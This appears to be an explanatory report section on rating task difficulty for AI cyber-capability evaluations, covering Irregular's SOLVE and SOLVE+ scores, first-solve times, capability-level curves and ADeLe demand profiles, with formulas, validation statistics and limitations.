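SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) rates the difficulty of tasks from 0 to 10. Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber challenges, published version 0.5 in 2025. It wanted to be able to say that a model reliably solves tasks of difficulty 3, struggles at 5 and fails at 7, without first paying people to attempt every task. AI developers also use SOLVE. According to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how Anthropic applied it.

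As Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* explains, an evaluator scores a complete challenge, including the files and hints that the solver receives. The same flaw can therefore get a higher score when the solver has no hint. The evaluator judges four components:

- **Code analysis** covers how hard the code is to read and understand, how long it is, and how much of it an attacker can reach.
- **Vulnerability discovery** covers how complicated the flaws are, how many kinds there are, and whether a flaw sits in one function or arises between programs.
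- **Exploit development** covers how hard it is to use the flaws once the solver knows them, how many techniques this takes, and how much supporting code.
- **Expert knowledge** covers anything the solver must know beyond general security skills, such as advanced cryptography.

Two of these components cover what a depth-of-knowledge level leaves out. A simple flaw in 50,000 lines of code gets a higher SOLVE score than the same flaw in 50 lines, but Webb's level would stay the same if the search were routine. SOLVE also separates specialised knowledge from complexity. Separating them would also help with biology questions, where raters often can't tell whether an item requires reasoning or a rare fact.

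Each component receives a score from 0 to 10. Irregular combines the four with a variation of a smooth maximum, a formula whose result stays close to the highest number put into it. The version in SOLVE+, a later extension, shows how this works:

S = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here the c's are the separate scores, n is the number of scores, and ln is the natural logarithm. The exponentials make a high score count far more than a low one, and subtracting n − 1 cancels the contribution of any score of zero. With scores of 7, 2, 2 and 2, the formula gives 7.0, while their average is 3.25. Raising the three low scores to 5 increases the result only to 7.3.

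This suits tasks in which a solver must overcome every obstacle, because an easy start doesn't help someone who can't do the hardest part. Webb's rule of rating an item by its highest demand has much the same effect.

Irregular describes tasks that score below 4 as easy enough for a newcomer to security research. Tasks that score from 4 to 6.9 suit an experienced researcher, those from 7 to 8.9 suit an expert, and those at 9 or above usually require top skills.

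### The test on 16 challenges

Irregular tested the score on DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It scored 16 challenges available from the start and compared the scores with three other measures. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| SOLVE score compared with | R² |
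|---|---|
| Difficulty stated by the challenge's authors | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved it (log scale) | 0.83 |
| Time until the first team solved it (log scale) | 0.72 |

The R² between the number of teams and the first-solve time was 0.88, and Irregular doesn't expect any rating to do better. By this standard SOLVE did well. But with only 16 challenges, the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.94, and the one around 0.72 from 0.37 to 0.90. The challenges also ranged from beginner to hard, which made them easier to rank. Irregular scored them after the competition, so any rater who knew the results could have been influenced by them.

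All 16 challenges came from one competition, so the test also can't show whether SOLVE's scores mean the same thing in different competitions, which should be their main advantage over labels such as "easy" and "hard".

Irregular acknowledges other weaknesses in the score. Three of the 16 challenges were clear outliers, and some formulas are too sensitive or not sensitive enough to their inputs. The judgements are subjective, so experts may score the same challenge differently, and an evaluator would need to measure rater agreement, as with depth of knowledge. Version 0.5 covers only challenges in which the solver can see the code.

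To give a task a SOLVE score, a rater must know its flaws and the intended solution. This takes time, and raters can't score a task in advance if nobody has found its flaws yet. That limitation affects some of the most realistic tests, such as FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that FrontierCyber uses real products with no planted flaws and no predefined route.

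Irregular meant the score to depend only on the challenge, not on who attempts it, but it warns that difficulty for people and for models may diverge significantly in future. Code length and expert knowledge are likely causes, since a model can read a long program quickly and may already know the specialised material. A challenge that scores high for either reason could be easy for a model, while one that depends on a subtle interaction between programs could remain hard.

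### SOLVE+ for long scenarios

Attacking a whole network involves more than finding and exploiting flaws, so Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents an extension with four more capabilities: gathering information, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Evaluators divide a scenario into steps and score every capability except planning at each step, guided by written descriptions. For example, when rating the scope of a search, 0 means the solver already has the information, and 5 can mean combining varied sources from several environments.

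The smooth maximum then combines the capabilities within each step and combines the steps into a scenario score. Evaluators score planning once for the whole scenario, divide that score by five and add it to the total, so it contributes at most two points. An extremely difficult scenario can score above 10, which avoids the fixed ceiling of Webb's level 4.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario based on the reported methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, which is within a newcomer's range, but the whole scenario scored 5.4. Planning added 0.84 points (4.2 divided by five), and the rest of the increase came from combining the steps.

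A long series of easy steps can therefore get a high score. Forty steps at 3.0 would combine to 6.6 before planning is counted, close to the top of the range for an experienced researcher. Webb's rules would leave forty routine steps at level 1. SOLVE+ is probably the better guide to whether someone will finish, because every step is another chance to fail. But a score of 6.6 does not mean that any step needs an experienced researcher, so Irregular reports each step's score next to the total. Counting the steps at each depth-of-knowledge level serves the same purpose.

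Like SOLVE, SOLVE+ uses a scale based on human skill, from newcomers to experts. Irregular scores difficulty for people because it considers difficulty for models "a less established concept". It suggests using the scores to estimate how much a model could help its user. If a model completes a step that normally takes an expert, the model gives a novice expert-level help with that step.

### First-solve time

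First-solve time is the time from a challenge's release until the first team in the competition solves it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used it to order 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

The measure predicted the results of 2024 models well. Without hints, they solved no challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but at least one model solved 73% of the quicker ones. That limit no longer holds, since Irregular reports that leading models have gone from single-digit scores on Cybench to nearly 100%.

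Some first-solve times are estimates, although they look objective. For one competition, Zhang and colleagues took the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved everything. For another, they relied on announcements the organisers posted by hand. In one, the organisers reported that four teams had solved a challenge 4 hours 52 minutes after the start. The researchers assumed that the organisers had released the challenge in a second batch at the four-hour mark, partly because it was labelled "easy", and recorded 52 minutes. If they were wrong, the true time could be more than five times as long.

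First-solve time also depends on how many teams compete. One of the competitions had 4,493 teams and another had a little over 500. If teams worked independently and their solving times followed an exponential distribution, nine times as many teams would cut the expected first-solve time to a ninth. Real teams differ in skill, so the effect is less regular, but a short time can still result from having many teams or strong ones rather than from an easy challenge.

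Solving times counted from the opening of a competition also include time when a team isn't working on the challenge. Teams choose which challenge to try first, live in different time zones and sometimes wait for a long computation to finish. Anthropic describes a competition that Claude entered 32 minutes late, and any solving time counted from the opening would have included that delay. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished 22nd of 161 teams if it had started on time.

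First-solve times have also become shorter. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) reports that times for 423 practice machines, released by the training company Hack The Box between 2017 and 2025, fell by about 16% a year, with a further drop after language models arrived. At that rate, a machine that took an hour in 2017 would take about 15 minutes eight years later. More recent times may reflect AI rather than human performance. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers in a 2026 competition used AI agents. An evaluator who uses such times as a human baseline would partly be comparing one model with another.

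These problems also affect time horizons. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* uses Cybench's first-solve times as the human times for those tasks. METR instead averages the times of skilled individuals who succeed. The fastest of several hundred teams will usually finish sooner than a typical professional, so horizons based on first-solve times will probably be shorter than METR's and are not directly comparable.

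### From success rates to a capability level

Once every task has a difficulty score, an evaluator can summarise a model's results as a single capability level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends running each task several times and plotting the success rate at each difficulty level as a curve. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

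Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of attempts at difficulty 3, 60% at difficulty 5, 20% at difficulty 7 and none at difficulty 9. With straight lines between these points, the success rate falls to 10% at difficulty 8, which is the model's capability level under a 10% threshold. A 50% threshold would put the level at 5.5, but the 10% threshold is more appropriate for modeling an attacker who can keep trying.

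The evaluator then compares the level with what a particular threat requires. A threat may require several capabilities, and more than one combination may be enough. In Irregular's framework, a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination.

The method works only if tasks at higher levels are harder for the model. Otherwise, the curve can cross the threshold more than once. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30%, 39% and 0% on FrontierCyber's levels from Easy to Elite, so its curve would cross a 35% threshold three times, and the model would have three possible capability levels. Each level also needs enough tasks that one unusual challenge doesn't move the curve, and the tasks within a level should be about equally hard.

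Depth of knowledge does not meet these requirements. A model may fail level 1 questions about rare facts and solve most level 3 questions, which would make the curve rise. The weakly defended network in The Last Ones and the hardened one in Zero Energy would share a single point at level 4. Irregular instead divides its challenge set into five difficulty levels based on the SOLVE score.

### Rating several demands at once

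ADeLe, which Nature published in 2026, replaces the single score with a profile. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and the volume of work. Each rating runs from 0 to "5+". If a question needs level 4 logic and a model's ability in logic is 2, an evaluator can predict a failure and give the reason. The ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters, scoring 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. They also predicted which questions a model would get right, with an AUROC of 0.838. AUROC is the probability that a question the model answered correctly had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Bloom's levels reached 0.659, less than the 0.729 from asking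 GPT-4o to rate difficulty from 1 to 5. In the harder of two tests on unfamiliar material, ADeLe fell to 0.747 and Bloom's levels to 0.582. Zhou and colleagues did not test Webb's scale, but it is also a short, single scale of thinking and would probably predict poorly too. The first version of ADeLe has no agent tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on cyber ranges or long biology projects.

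Other schemes combine existing scales. Karin Hess's grid, published by UEN, an education network in Utah, crosses Webb's four levels with Bloom's six processes. "Analyse" appears at every level, from finding a fact in a table to comparing many sources, so a rater will find it harder to choose a level from the verb alone. The grid also puts carrying out an already designed investigation at level 3 and a project that includes defining the problem at level 4, a useful distinction for agent tasks. *Characterizing Knowledge Graph Tasks in LLM Benchmarks Using Cognitive Complexity Frameworks* (Todorovikj, Meyer and Martin, 2025) applies a similar idea to nine AI benchmark tasks about networks of linked facts. It rates the minimum each task requires on three scales: Bloom's processes, the type of knowledge, and the number of relationships a solver must handle at once. The ratings revealed gaps in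 the benchmark, since six tasks were low on relationships, three were medium and none was high, and no task required evaluation. The paper does not check whether the ratings predict models' scores.

The table compares the main options for a dangerous-capability suite.

| | Depth of knowledge | Time horizon | SOLVE | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is judged** | Thinking a task requires | Human working time, then model success | Difficulty of finding and exploiting flaws | 18 separate demands |
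| **Who judges** | Panel of people | Skilled people who attempt the tasks; experts estimate some times | Security expert who knows the solution | Language model, checked against people |
| **Cost** | Low to moderate | High, especially for long tasks | Moderate | Low per question |
| **Range at the top** | Stops at level 4 | Limited by the longest tasks | 10, though SOLVE+ can go higher | Open in principle, but the top rating is "5+" |
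| **Fields covered** | Most subjects, but not manual skill | Mainly software, machine learning and cyber | Flaws in visible code; SOLVE+ adds whole cyber operations | Written questions in many subjects, no agent tasks |
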